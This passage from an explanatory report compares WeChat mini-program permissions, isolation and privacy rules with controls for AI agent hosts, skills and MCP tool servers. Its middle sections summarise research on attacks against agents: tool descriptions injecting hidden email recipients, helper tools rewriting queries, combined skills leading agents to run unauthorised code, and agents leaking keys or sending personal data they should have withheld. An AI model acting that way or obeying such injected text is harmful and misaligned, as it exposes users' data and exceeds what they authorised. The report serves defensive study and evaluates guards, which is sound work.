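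User approval seems most likely to remain for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to describe. Payment is a good example. WeChat's AI assistant still leaves it to the user, who can check the payee and the amount in a few seconds. An agent host could copy the plug-in payment page by displaying the details itself, in a form that neither the skill nor the model can change. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker who has misled the model may also mislead the user.

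### Narrower grants and spending limits

Other controls reduce the damage from a bad action even if nobody notices it. Narrower scopes are the simplest. For example, someone who uses RADAAR's plugin only for a weekly report on their posts would be safer with an API key that can read statistics but can't publish, but the service has to offer such a key. Some limits are hard to express as scopes. Permission to send email usually covers any recipient and any content, so an agent allowed to reply to a colleague can also write to a stranger.

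A task-limited grant also expires when the task ends. For a tea order, the host could give the agent the user's location once, let it use one shop's ordering function, and withdraw both permissions when the order is complete, so an injection that arrived the next day could not abuse them. WeChat's rule is less strict because the shop keeps its access until the user withdraws it or deletes the mini-program.

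Someone has to decide which permissions a task needs. If the model can request more during the task, a prompt injection can trigger those requests. The host could set the permissions before the agent reads any outside content, and ask the user about later additions. This works better for ordering tea than for planning someone's week, because neither the user nor the agent knows at the start which services the planning will require.

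A spending limit caps losses even when no one can predict what the agent will do. If the payment service lets an agent spend no more than 50 yuan a day, even an attacker who fully controls the model can take no more than that. The limit has to cover total spending, because an agent with a limit of 50 yuan per purchase could make a hundred purchases. It must also be outside the model's control, because a budget in the agent's instructions is only text, which an injection can contradict.

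Money is unusually easy to limit because small losses add up slowly. Data is harder to limit this way, since a single message can reveal an entire address book and a daily limit on disclosing passwords would make no sense. A host could restrict combinations of actions, for example by requiring approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read both private files and untrusted content. In the address book example, the approval prompt would appear before the agent contacted the tea shop and could show what the agent was about to send. However, the host would have to track everything the agent had read, and an assistant that handles email all day would meet both conditions almost immediately.

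## Isolation, identity and secret keys

Permissions work only if the host can tell which program is making a request and can keep the result from other programs. Super-apps therefore give each mini-program its own storage, identifier and keys. Researchers have found ways around these protections, often because the super-app left a check to developers who omitted it. Agents have the further problem that one model reads the text from all their components together.

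### Separate storage and separate names

When a customer opens the tea shop's mini-program, WeChat runs its front end in a sandbox with its own storage. According to Yang and colleagues, the mini-program can save and open files only through special addresses that lead to that storage. It therefore can't read what a pharmacy's mini-program has saved on the same phone.

Each mini-program has a public app ID, which works rather like a username. The tea shop's developer uses this ID and their master key, the AppSecret, to prove to WeChat that a request comes from them.

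WeChat also gives each customer a different identifier, called an OpenID, in every mini-program. *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (Baskaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that WeChat derives it by encrypting the customer's WeChat ID with the app ID. The tea shop sees the same OpenID whenever the customer returns, but the pharmacy sees a different one. The two shops therefore can't match their customer lists by OpenID, though they can by phone number if the customer gave it to both.

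### Login, from temporary code to session

Zhang, Yang and Lin (2023), in *Don't Leak Your Keys*, set out how a mini-program logs a user in:

1. The tea shop's front end calls `wx.login`, and WeChat returns a code that belongs to this customer and expires after five minutes.
2. The front end sends the code to the shop's server.
3. The server sends WeChat the code, the app ID and the AppSecret.
4. WeChat checks all three and returns the customer's OpenID and a session key, which decrypts data such as the phone number.
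5. The server opens its own session for the customer, and the front end refers to that session in later requests.

The code identifies the customer, and the AppSecret identifies the developer making the request. Someone who steals the code can't use it without the AppSecret, and the developer can't use the AppSecret alone to collect data about people who have never opened the shop. The session key expires after five minutes by default, though WeChat adjusts this according to use.

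For services that don't involve a particular user, such as reading text from a photo, the server needs only the app ID and AppSecret. WeChat exchanges them for an access token that lasts two hours. The AppSecret is the only key in the system without an expiry date.

### Confusion over which program is calling

A mini-program can display web pages from other companies. If the tea shop's mini-program shows a map company's page and that page asks the host for the customer's location, the host has to decide whether the request comes from the shop or the map company.

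Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identity Confusion in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems*, found that super-apps used three kinds of identity to decide this, and that attackers could abuse each of them:

- **Web domain.** A malicious mini-program could load a page from a trusted domain and gain that domain's privileges. The page could also change during the check, so that the host approved one domain while running content from another.
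- **App ID.** An attacker could get a hostile page to open inside a trusted mini-program, whose app ID then passed the check. Some hosts looked only at how a web address ended, so a rule that allowed "tea.com" might also allow "eviltea.com".
- **Capability.** This is a secret that the super-app shares with a mini-program. Attackers could often obtain it by calling undocumented functions that had no protection.

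The researchers examined 47 popular super-apps, using a broader definition than Yang and colleagues, who found 15. All 47 had at least one of these flaws, on both Android and iOS. An attacker could gain extra privileges in 38 of the apps, obtain private data in 35, and carry out phishing in 31. The worst attacks could manipulate a user's financial account or install malware on the phone.

These figures count apps that an attacker could exploit, and the study doesn't report attacks on real users. The researchers helped the companies fix the flaws, which could be slow. They met Alipay's staff every month for six months before Alipay fixed its flaw.

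### Forged messages between mini-programs

Mini-programs run as separate processes, but they sometimes need to work together. Suppose the tea shop uses another company's mini-program to take payment. The shop's mini-program gives WeChat the payment program's app ID and a message with the price and order number. WeChat opens the payment program and delivers the message with the sender's app ID. After the customer pays, the payment program sends back the message "Success".

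Before preparing the tea, the shop should check that this message came from the payment program. If it doesn't, an attacker can send the same message from a different mini-program and get the tea for free. Yang, Zhang and Lin named this attack in *Cross Miniapp Request Forgery* (2022). They also used it to view other people's webcams and log in to other people's accounts.

The team built a tool that searches a mini-program's code for a missing sender check, and ran it on 2,571,490 WeChat and 148,512 Baidu mini-programs. Only 52,394 of the WeChat programs and 494 of the Baidu ones exchanged messages with other mini-programs. Of these, 50,281 WeChat programs (96%) and 493 Baidu programs (99.8%) did not check the sender.

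A missing check matters only if a forged message can trigger something valuable. Judging by the functions the programs used, the researchers estimated that 55% of the unchecked WeChat programs and 7% of the unchecked Baidu programs could suffer direct harm. They did not attack all of these programs to confirm the estimate.

WeChat had supplied the correct sender ID every time, so the weakness was relying on developers to use it. Alipay lets a mini-program list the senders it accepts and filters out messages from others. Forged requests were still a problem after 2022. *MiniCAT* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in requests to a mini-program's individual pages, which affected some programs with millions of users.

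### Secret keys in public code

Anyone with some technical skill can unpack a mini-program's front end and read it, so the AppSecret must never be there. Baskaran and colleagues collected 115,392 WeChat mini-programs in 2021 and unpacked 110,993. Their software searched the code for AppSecrets and tested each one with WeChat. It found valid keys in 36,425 programs, or 32.8% of those unpacked. Among 10,000 Baidu mini-programs, it found 112.

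In February 2023, the team collected another 9,824 WeChat mini-programs and found a valid key in 26.2% of them. It also retried the 36,425 keys from 2021, and 36,293 (99.6%) still worked. WeChat had meanwhile begun to reject new submissions that contained an AppSecret, which the team confirmed by submitting one, but this rule did not affect keys that were already public.

As a second defence, WeChat let developers list the internet addresses from which their AppSecret would work. The feature was off by default, and only 33 of the 110,993 mini-programs used it.

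*Don't Leak Your Keys* reports a far lower rate. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,450,586 WeChat mini-programs and found valid keys in 40,880, or 1.2%. Both teams tested the keys with WeChat, so false alarms can't explain the difference. The smaller collection may have included an unusual number of mini-programs by careless developers, or the larger search may have missed many keys. The rate for WeChat as a whole is uncertain, but both studies found tens of thousands of working keys. Some belonged to large companies, including Tencent itself.

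With a leaked key, an attacker can take over other people's accounts. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a Nestlé mini-program, using two of their own accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim. They logged in normally as the attacker, intercepted the login code and used the leaked AppSecret to get the attacker's session key from WeChat. They then requested the attacker's phone number, which WeChat encrypted and sent to their phone to be passed on to Nestlé's server. They used the session key to decrypt the number, replaced it with the victim's and encrypted it again. Nestlé's server decrypted the result and opened the victim's account.

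The encryption was meant to prevent this tampering, but it depended on a key that the attacker could now request. Similar changes could add thousands of steps to a participant's count in a bank's walking promotion or make it look as though someone had shared an advert with many group chats. Attackers could also use the AppSecret to run up charges for WeChat's paid services. Nestlé has fixed its mini-program, and WeChat has added a function that lets a server check whether encrypted data is genuine.

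### Checks on the wrong side of the connection

Even when the keys stay secret, the server must check who is asking for what. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026 NDSS security conference) examines mini-programs that store data in cloud space provided by the super-app. The super-app identifies the connected user to the developer's cloud code, and the developer must then decide which records that user may see or change.

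Many developers got this wrong. One mini-program sent a phone number from the user's phone to the cloud, which returned the name and home address belonging to that number. An attacker could alter the mini-program's code on their own phone to send somebody else's number and receive that person's details. Super-apps try to detect altered code, but the check runs on the same phone, where the attacker can disable it.

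The researchers started with 1,248,815 mini-programs from WeChat, TikTok, Alipay and Baidu, and found 22,695 that kept sensitive data in these cloud services. Their tool analyzed the front-end code and carefully probed the cloud. For example, it logged in as a new user and checked whether it received someone else's record, without keeping that record. Three experts then reviewed everything the tool had flagged.

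They confirmed insecure handling in 2,815 mini-programs, or 12.4% of those that used the cloud services. In 919, the developer had put the identity check on the phone, so the cloud sent everyone's data and relied on the front end to hide most of it. In 1,896, the cloud trusted an identifier sent by the phone, as in the address example. In 993, users could change records such as their own account balance. Some programs had more than one of these faults.

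The affected programs had more than 70 million users in total. A hospital's program exposed patients' medical information, and a program that sold access to ChatGPT let users add credit without paying. By the time of publication, 893 developers had fixed their programs or taken them down.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the super-app's central login misleads developers into thinking it protects their data too. They recommend that super-apps label sensitive records with the owner's ID and check ownership themselves. Making the host responsible would also help with forged messages and leaked keys, because a host can fix its own default once instead of relying on millions of developers to remember a check.

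### One context for many components

An agent's host can also run components separately. It can give each skill's scripts their own container, and tool servers already run as separate programs, some on other computers. But the model still reads text from all of them together in its context, so one component's text can change how the model uses another, even if a container stops the first component's code from reading the second's files.

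*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol does not isolate servers from one another by default. For example, a malicious server can write a tool description that makes the agent add a hidden recipient whenever it sends email through a different server. The malicious server never contacts the email server, which receives what looks like a normal request from the user's agent.

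*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a similar attack on a real video search tool that expects its input in an unusual format. The researchers added a second tool for preparing input in that format, and agents began to call it before each search. The second tool prepared the input correctly, but it also saw every query and could replace one. In the demonstration, it changed a search for a politician into a search for scandals about that politician, while the search tool itself worked correctly.

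To see how common the weakness was, the researchers wrote software that generated such helper tools and tested them against 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index. They could insert a malicious tool into the agent's work with at least 75% of the real tools. Of the affected tools, 72% also let the attacker collect data, and 68% let the attacker alter results. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the rates may differ for current ones. Four existing defences, including filters for unnecessary tools and detectors for malicious prompts, did not prevent the attacks.

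Sometimes a skill affects the agent without being opened, whereas a WeChat mini-program that nobody opens has no effect on the tea shop. *The Regression Tax* (2026) describes an agent that correctly answered a question with 37.708% when it had no skills. With skills available, its answer changed in a way that matched the words "revised" and "customs" in two of their descriptions, although the agent never read the skills. The effect can also be helpful. In one setup where skills clearly improved the results, the agent used no skill in 52 of the 62 newly solved tasks.

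### Harmless skills that conflict

Skills that each pass inspection can also cause harm in combination. *CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software development. One skill checks the status of a release, another gathers the files needed to reproduce a fault, and a third runs the configured tests. Together they can lead an agent to run code from a submitted package, although nobody authorised this. The second skill gathered the files only as evidence, but the agent dropped that restriction when it passed them on.

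The researchers wrote 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business. For each field, they collected 49 to 73 real skills from ClawHub that had passed security checks. They used a language model to design extra skills that also passed the checks but were likely to interact badly with the existing ones. They limited these additions to 5% of the original collection's size, or at most three skills.

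Five models in three agent programs attempted every task with and without the additions, for a total of 4,320 pairs of runs. The share of runs that broke a rule rose from 35.02% to 58.45% with the additions. The first figure is high partly because the researchers built each task around a particular risk, so neither figure estimates how often agents break rules in everyday use. The increase is more informative because the tasks and the agents' permissions were the same in both conditions. The number of serious alerts from a skill scanner did not change.

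Super-apps had a version of this problem, since forged messages also exploit the way programs work together. But a mini-program receives a message in named fields, with the sender's ID attached, at a point where its developer can add a check. An agent's context has no such point between one skill and the next.

### Credentials in the model's context

A shared context also makes it easier to leak a password or access key. If a script prints a key, the host adds the output to the context, and an attacker can later use prompt injection to make the model send them the key. In an ordinary program, the attacker would first need access to the file where the output was stored.

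*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied both accidental leaks and deliberate theft. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) summarises its results. The researchers sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP and found leaks in 520, about 3%. In 76.3% of cases, they had to read the instructions and the code together to find the problem. For example, code that prints a key might look harmless until the instructions tell the agent to repeat the output.

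*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites an earlier study in which printed output accounted for 73.5% of the issues. It looked for the same fault in a different collection, of roughly 48,700 skills. An automated search flagged 2,511 skills, 433 of which had some sign of a credential near the print command. The researchers read all 433 and found only 22 that printed a real secret. Most of the others printed something like a file path or the name of a key.

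They then used a broader test to pick out 652 of the remaining flagged skills and read 100 of those. About 11% had real leaks, which suggests another 70 or so among the 652. The search examined code without running it, so it would also miss secrets that appear only when a skill runs.

An AppSecret belongs to the developer, but an agent often works with the user's own keys. Leaking one of those keys can expose the user's email or company files, including data the skill didn't need.

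### Four ways to restore the boundaries

| Defence | What it protects against | What it misses | Precedent in super-apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | One component's text influencing the use of another | Instructions hidden in the results that pass between contexts | Separate storage and processes |
| Tracking where data came from | Data reaching a person or action it was not meant for | Harm that the rules allow | Little; WeChat names a message's sender but doesn't follow the contents |
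| Short-lived credentials held by the host | Keys leaking through the context | Harmful requests that the host carries out for the model | AppSecret on the server, temporary codes on the phone |
| Tokens bound to one tool server | A server reusing the user's token elsewhere | An agent tricked into calling the right server for the wrong purpose | User tokens tied to one mini-program |

With separate contexts, the host gives different parts of a task to different model sessions. Suppose an agent has to choose a tea shop from customer reviews. One session, with no tools or personal data, could read the reviews and return only a score from one to five. A hidden instruction in a review could then distort the score but could not reach the session that holds the user's address book. The protection is much weaker if the first session returns a paragraph, because the paragraph can also contain an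 instruction. Many tasks need more than a number, and each extra session costs money and takes time.

Separate contexts would also reduce the influence of unused skills if the host showed each session only the descriptions it needed. Super-apps have long kept mini-programs apart, but they only had to separate code and files, so separating what a model reads is new.

Tracking where data came from is the least familiar of the four. The host records the source of each piece of information and any limits on its use, and checks them before the agent does something with consequences. Zheng and colleagues built a guard that does this before an agent sends information out, changes a record or runs code. It examines the earlier steps and checks whether the data may be used this way and whether anyone authorised the action. If either check fails, it blocks the action or prompts for confirmation.

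In tests with five models in OpenClaw, the guard cut rule violations on the recruiting tasks from 65.28% of runs to 6.67%. On comparable harmless tasks, agents succeeded in 65.00% of runs with the guard and 66.67% without it, so it barely interfered with legitimate work. The result is promising, but it comes from only one of the four fields. The guard could also consult the company's visible rules, whereas most people have never written down what their personal assistant may do with each kind of information.

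Keeping credentials in the host closely follows WeChat's design. The model writes a request to read the calendar, and the host then adds the key. Because the key never enters the model's context, a prompt injection can't extract it. Scripts are harder to handle because they are often written to take the key directly and may then print it. The host can instead send a script's requests through a small program that adds the key before forwarding them. WeChat's cloud service works similarly. Baskaran and colleagues note that developers' code there can call WeChat's functions without supplying an AppSecret or token.

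Short lifetimes limit the damage if a key leaks. Nearly all the AppSecrets that were public in 2021 still worked in 2023, while a access token from 2021 would have expired after two hours. But anyone with the AppSecret could request a new token, so the host has to protect the long-lived credential it uses to get short-lived ones.

A bound token names the one tool server that may accept it. If the tea shop's tool server receives a token and tries it on the user's calendar service, the calendar service should refuse it. WeChat ties each user token to one mini-program for the same reason. Each server's developers have to add this check, and judging by the record of mini-program developers, many would forget. The host can help by requesting a separate token for every server and never sending one general-purpose token to several.

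Neither bound tokens nor host-held keys would stop the attack that adds a hidden recipient to the user's emails, because the agent calls the correct email server and the host supplies the correct token. To catch the extra recipient, the host would have to detect that the address came from another server's tool description and not from the user.

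## Who collects personal data, the developer and the platform

Even if every permission and boundary works, two parties get personal data when a customer orders tea. The tea shop learns the customer's address and phone number. WeChat runs the shop's mini-program, so it can observe what the customer does there. WeChat has detailed rules for how the shop collects data, but they don't limit WeChat's own data collection.

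### How WeChat blocks undeclared collection

Before submitting a mini-program's code, the developer has to write a privacy notice for users. Under WeChat's *Weixin Mini Program User Privacy Protection Guidelines*, the notice must list each kind of data the program collects, the purpose, the storage period and any embedded plug-ins. The tea shop might state that it uses the customer's location to find the nearest branch and keeps that data for 180 days. WeChat checks which of its interfaces the program calls, requires the matching entries in the notice and reviews the stated purposes.

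WeChat's *Guidelines on User Privacy Protection for Configuring Mini Programs* extend this duty to data that developers collect without a WeChat interface. Developers can revise the notice at any time, but a change takes effect only after approval, according to WeChat's *User privacy policy*.

WeChat has enforced the notice in software since 17 October 2023, according to its *Privacy Policy Development Guide*. WeChat disables `getLocation` in the tea shop's mini-program unless the shop has declared that it collects location. Even then, the function stays blocked for each customer until they agree to the notice.

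When the front end calls `getLocation` for a customer who hasn't agreed, WeChat holds the call and signals the front end to show the notice. The shop can design the notice but has to use WeChat's consent button. According to WeChat's *wx.onNeedPrivacyAuthorization(function listener)*, WeChat checks that someone has tapped the button before letting the call continue. If the shop shows nothing, WeChat displays a standard notice. If the customer refuses, the call fails, and WeChat won't show the standard notice again for at least ten seconds.

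The customer agrees to the whole notice at once, and this agreement is separate from the permission scopes. If the shop later starts collecting step counts, WeChat blocks only the new function until the customer agrees again.

The block works only when data passes through a WeChat interface, so it doesn't cover a phone number the customer types into an ordinary text box. The customer can also tap a button to ask the shop to delete a phone number it already has, but WeChat has to rely on the shop to delete it.

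### Comparing the notices with the code

Before WeChat introduced the block, few mini-programs had a privacy notice. *Do as You Say* (2023) collected 100,000 mini-programs and found notices for only 2,998.

*MiniScope* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 127,460 WeChat mini-programs. The study's software analysed each program's code and ran it on virtual phones, because WeChat downloads some parts only when a user opens them. It found that 33,570 programs collected personal data, but only 10,786 of all those examined had a valid notice. At least two-thirds of the programs that collected data therefore had no valid notice.

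A language model then extracted the declared data from the 10,786 notices, and the researchers compared it with what the programs did. They found undeclared collection in 614 programs (5.7%). One had declared four kinds of data but also used the camera, step counts and addresses. More programs, 3,599 (33.4%), declared data they didn't appear to collect. For example, an online ordering program listed 19 kinds and used three.

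The researchers tried to contact 2,282 developers. Of these, 46 replied, and 44 of them accepted the findings at least in part. Most of those who accepted them fully said their notices still listed data for features they had removed. The other two developers disagreed because the software had missed some of their pages, which open only when a user scans a QR code. The 33.4% figure may therefore be somewhat too high.

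*MiniScope* appeared in January 2024, so its data probably come mostly from before the block. The block should since have stopped undeclared use of WeChat's interfaces, but it gives developers a reason to declare too much, because a missing entry breaks a function and an unnecessary one has little effect on the developer unless WeChat's reviewers object. If a program declares 19 kinds of data but needs only three, a customer who agrees to the list learns almost nothing about which three it needs.

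### What WeChat records in other companies' programs

These studies looked at developers, but *What WeChat Knows* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines what WeChat itself collects while people use mini-programs. WeChat encrypts nearly all traffic to its servers with its own protocol, MMTLS, so the usual tools for inspecting traffic don't work. The researchers reverse-engineered the Android app and found that it encrypts each message twice. They then ran WeChat on a phone they fully controlled, copied the keys from the app's memory and used them to decrypt the recorded traffic.

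They tried 170 popular mini-programs and obtained data from 104. Many of the others required a Chinese phone number or an identity check. Where a program allowed it, they edited a profile, ran a search and opened pages. They typed distinctive text into the profile and search boxes and looked for it in the decrypted messages. For pages, they looked for something that identified the content, such as a product's name, and did not count an ID number alone.

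The table shows how often WeChat received each activity, as a share of the programs in which the researchers could perform it.

| Activity | All mini-programs | Health | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a profile | 84.3% of 51 | 68.4% of 19 | 83.3% of 12 |
| Searching | 72.9% of 85 | 76.7% of 30 | 70.8% of 24 |
| Opening pages | 76.0% of 96 | 89.7% of 39 | 77.3% of 22 |

The study included 40 health programs. The researchers could browse pages in 39 of them, and WeChat received browsing data from 35. One of the 35 was Baidu Health, which belongs to another large technology company. When a researcher opened a doctor's page there, WeChat received the doctor's name, department, hospital and consultation fees. From a shopping program, WeChat received the name and price of a pair of shoes, the search that had led to them and the time of the tap.

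The data probably feed WeChat's analytics service, which shows developers how visitors use their programs. WeChat enrols every mini-program automatically, and neither users nor developers can opt out. When the researchers tested an open-source program that never called the analytics functions, WeChat still received the address of each page and the time spent on it. Developers can reduce the tracking by keeping product names and search terms out of page addresses, but users can avoid it only by not using mini-programs.

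Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat?* (2023), an earlier report by some of the same researchers, found that WeChat's messaging and social feed sent little more data than those features needed, and that mini-programs produced the most detailed tracking. It also found that when a user let a mini-program use their location, WeChat sent more location data to its own servers. A customer who agrees to share their location with the tea shop may therefore be sharing it with WeChat too, although the notice is about the shop.

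WeChat partly discloses this collection. Its privacy policy for accounts with mainland Chinese phone numbers mentions logs of mini-program browsing and use, but not the analytics service. The policy for other accounts implies that only the developers' policies apply to mini-programs.

When the researchers separately reported weaknesses in the encryption, Tencent confirmed the findings and said it would improve the inner of the two layers. Wang and colleagues record no response from Tencent about the tracking.

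The researchers used accounts with American and Canadian numbers and couldn't make payments, so WeChat may collect more from users in China. Decrypted traffic shows what reaches WeChat's servers, but not how long Tencent keeps the data or what else it does with them.

### What a tool server receives

When a mini-program calls `getLocation`, it gets only a location. An agent's model decides what to include in each request to a tool server, so the server may receive private information that its developer never wanted. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The weather service needs only the city, but the agent sends the hospital's name and full address, which suggests that the user has cancer.

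Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Depending on the model, 81–88% of the tool calls contained private data that the tool didn't need. Explicitly telling the models to share as little as possible reduced this to 36–76%. The test was small, and all three models are now old.

Newer models behave similarly. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The researchers had marked which values the agent could send, which it should ask about and which it should withhold. On ordinary tasks, the models completed 97% of the work but sent values they should have withheld or asked about at an average rate of 84%. When booking a hotel, for instance, an agent might add the user's passport number and home address from a stored profile.

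Data can also pass from one tool server to another. In *MCPHunt* (2026), five models moved data between servers against the test's rules in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases. Instructions to the models lowered the rate to as little as 0.3%, but the effect varied by model.

Many of these recipients are outside the user's computer. *Ads for Agents* (2026) counted 332,130 MCP servers available only remotely, 151,497 available only as local packages, and 21,129 available in both forms. Some of the remote servers may no longer work, since only 30.5% completed a connection when the researchers contacted them in November 2026. A local server can also forward data to an outside service.

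Some developers ask for too much data. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) studied Actions, which connected customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, to outside services. The researchers gathered 4,592 Actions in May 2024 and inferred from their written specifications what data each one collected. A fifth collected ten or more items. They also found that 9.1% of GPTs included Actions that collected passwords or other credentials, even though OpenAI prohibited this.

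OpenAI required each Action to have a privacy policy but said it might not review the apps. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected. This figure can't be compared directly with the *MiniScope* results because the two studies counted different kinds of data. Still, it suggests that a disclosure rule achieves little if the platform doesn't check the disclosures. The figure also describes an older platform, since OpenAI launched a newer one, ChatGPT Apps, in October 2025 (*Confused ChatGPT*, 2026).

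### What the agent's host sees and keeps

WeChat has to infer much of what a customer does from page addresses and taps, whereas an agent's host has the text of the user's requests, the files the agent opens and the tools' results. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the text too, even if the user runs the agent on their own computer, as people can with OpenClaw.

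The host may also receive secrets that nobody meant to send. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found that 1,317 (12.4%) had a route by which credentials or personal data could leak, for example into a log or the result that the server returns to the model. The figure counts possible leaks, because the researchers did not observe the servers in use.

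The company's terms determine what happens to the text afterwards. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) summarises OpenAI's privacy policy, under which the company collects what users write and upload, along with account details, device data and logs. OpenAI may share personal information with affiliates and with companies that provide hosting, analytics, security and customer support. The study contrasts this with the narrower account of data sharing on ChatGPT's Google Play page. It also cites a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, as an example of how much data such a partner can hold.

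In 2024 Wu and colleagues reported that OpenAI also intended to use people's conversations with GPTs, for example to train its models. Users could ask OpenAI to delete their data, but this might not delete copies that an Action had sent to its developer. WeChat's delete button has a similar weakness.

A host company doesn't have to keep all the data it processes. Anthropic, for example, has an arrangement under which it retains none of an organisation's data. But features that remember earlier conversations need stored data, and *Position* (2025) warns that such memory, along with voice recordings and uploaded images, can build up a detailed profile of a user.

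### Which rules carry over

An agent registry could adopt WeChat's declared-purpose rule for tool servers. Each server would list what kinds of data it receives, why, and how long it stores them. The host would block any undeclared data and hold the first call involving declared data until the user agreed.

MCP would need an addition to support this. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a consent step in which a server publishes a usage policy that the agent must accept, and notes that the protocol's November 2025 specification has no such step. That policy sets rules for the agent, but a similar document could describe what the server does with data. The proposal includes a hash of the policy, so the host could detect a change and ask the user again.

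The host would also have to inspect what the model writes. Fu and Fu cite a study of 2,344 interfaces for GPTs in which 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "query". Even if a weather service truthfully declares that it receives a search query, the agent could put the hospital's name in that query.

Before the call leaves the host, Fu and Fu's ArguShield system checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this server should have it. It then sends the value, removes it or asks the user. On ordinary tasks, this cut the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 84% to 9%, and agents still completed 97% of the tasks, provided that the user approved every request. Simply telling the models to protect privacy reduced disclosure to about 4%, but they completed only about 75% of the tasks.

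ArguShield had an advantage in the test because it could judge what each task needed from the task's written criteria for success, which a host wouldn't normally have. Frequent questions could also lead users to approve everything. Li and Xu's system avoids some questions by rewriting the value, for example by replacing the hospital's address with "New York, NY".

Over-declaring would probably also occur with agent skills and plugins. *MCP-38* describes tool servers that gain permissions as developers add features and keep those permissions after the features are gone, much like the outdated notices on WeChat. Registries would have to review the stated purposes and remove old entries, which takes more work than checking that a notice exists.

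None of this restrains the host. WeChat can block the tea shop because the location has to pass through WeChat, but no other party can block WeChat in the same way. The host may even need to see more data to protect the user from developers. ArguShield, for instance, has to read a passport number before it can withhold it.

Running the check on the user's device would help, as long as the device did not report the contents to the host company. An open-source host is also easier to examine, because people can read its code to see what it sends without having to decrypt its traffic, as WeChat's protocol required. If the model is remote, though, they still can't see what its provider does with the text. Limits on the company itself have to come from its contracts, the law or users who can move to another host.

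### Security logs and privacy

A host has good reason to keep some records. When researchers identify a malicious skill, a host with no logs can't tell which users loaded it or what it did on their computers. A host can detect some attacks, such as the leak of an address book, only by looking at several actions together. It may detect others only by comparing many users, for example if a tool server works normally when scanned but attacks a few customers.

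Organisations whose data Anthropic doesn't retain can't use its scan for malicious skills, so an organisation can already face a choice between avoiding data retention and having its skills scanned.

The objection is that even harmless-looking logs can reveal a great deal. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, using internal data from Alipay. Several of them work for Alipay's affiliate Ant Group. In their scenario, an employee can't see customers' private details but can see which mini-programs people open and how they tap and scroll. The employee obtains the private details of 200 users from leaked databases and trains a model to connect those details with the logs.

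The researchers applied the model to more than 219,000 users. For over 16.1% of them, it inferred private attributes with an accuracy above 95.5%. The users had not typed these attributes into the logs. How fast someone taps, for example, can indicate their age.

The study also covered the privacy policies of 31 super-apps, and only WeChat's mentioned collecting a history of the mini-programs a person uses. After the researchers contacted the companies, four agreed to change their privacy statements. An agent's logs may reveal even more than this history because they can contain the user's own words, so an employee who reads them may not need to infer anything.

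A host could trace a malicious skill without recording the full conversation. It needs the skill's hash, the tool servers contacted, the kinds of data sent and the times. ArguShield's log similarly records which field held a value and why the system sent or withheld it. The full text could stay on the user's device unless the user chose to share it after an incident. The host would then miss some attacks, because a stolen password and a harmless reference number can look the same without the text.

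Even the shorter log needs protection because, like the records in the Alipay test, it mostly shows which services people use and how. A record that someone's agent contacts a cancer clinic every week is sensitive even without the messages. The host could delete such records after a few weeks, let only its security staff read them, and keep them out of advertising and model training. Users would still have to trust the company to follow these rules, as WeChat's users do now.

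## How WeChat changed its controls when an AI assistant began calling mini-programs

WeChat designed the controls described so far for mini-programs that a person opens and operates. On 8 June 2026 it invited developers to let its AI assistant, Xiaowei, operate their mini-programs too, and on 20 June it released Xiaowei to a small group of users. According to *这次，微信赌上了一切* (黄青春, 2026), when one of these users orders a takeaway, Xiaowei finds the shop and fills in the order, and the user only has to confirm and pay. WeChat still verifies the developer, distributes the package and runs the front end, but Xiaowei now makes many of the choices that customers used to make by tapping.

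### Automatic mode and development mode

*小程序开发者可接入微信AI，但需主动授权* (Wei, 2026) describes two ways for developers to connect a mini-program to the assistant. In automatic mode, the developer only has to give permission. WeChat reads the source code when the developer submits a version for review, and analyses the pages so that the assistant can operate them directly. In development mode, the developer writes a skill for the assistant, and WeChat evaluates and reviews the skill before the assistant may call it.

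A developer can use both modes at once. 黄 notes that if both are off, the assistant can't recommend or call the mini-program, but people can still open it as before.

Automatic mode suits a tea shop that has no programmers, but the shop gives up some control. TMTPost's *小微灰度的第130天* (October 2026, labeled as AI-generated) reports that developers can't influence how the assistant interprets their mini-program or presents it to users. Some developers also asked whether their advertising and usage statistics would still work if the assistant operated the pages, and got no clear answer.

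In June the assistant seems to have relied heavily on operating pages. The technology commentator 卫夕指北 tried it for a day and reported in *微信6年来最大改版* that it often worked by reading the screen. To buy a film ticket, for example, the user still had to open the mini-program for the last step.

Automatic mode keeps the existing buttons and prompts, but it makes a tap weaker evidence of consent. WeChat treats picking a photo, or tapping the consent button on a privacy notice, as the user's agreement. If the assistant can tap too, WeChat has to distinguish the assistant's taps from the user's. It should be able to, since it makes both the assistant and the client. Wei's account of the announcement doesn't list any buttons that the assistant must leave to the user.

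Reading pages also exposes the assistant to prompt injection, for example from customer reviews that the tea shop displays beside its menu.

### What a mini-program skill contains

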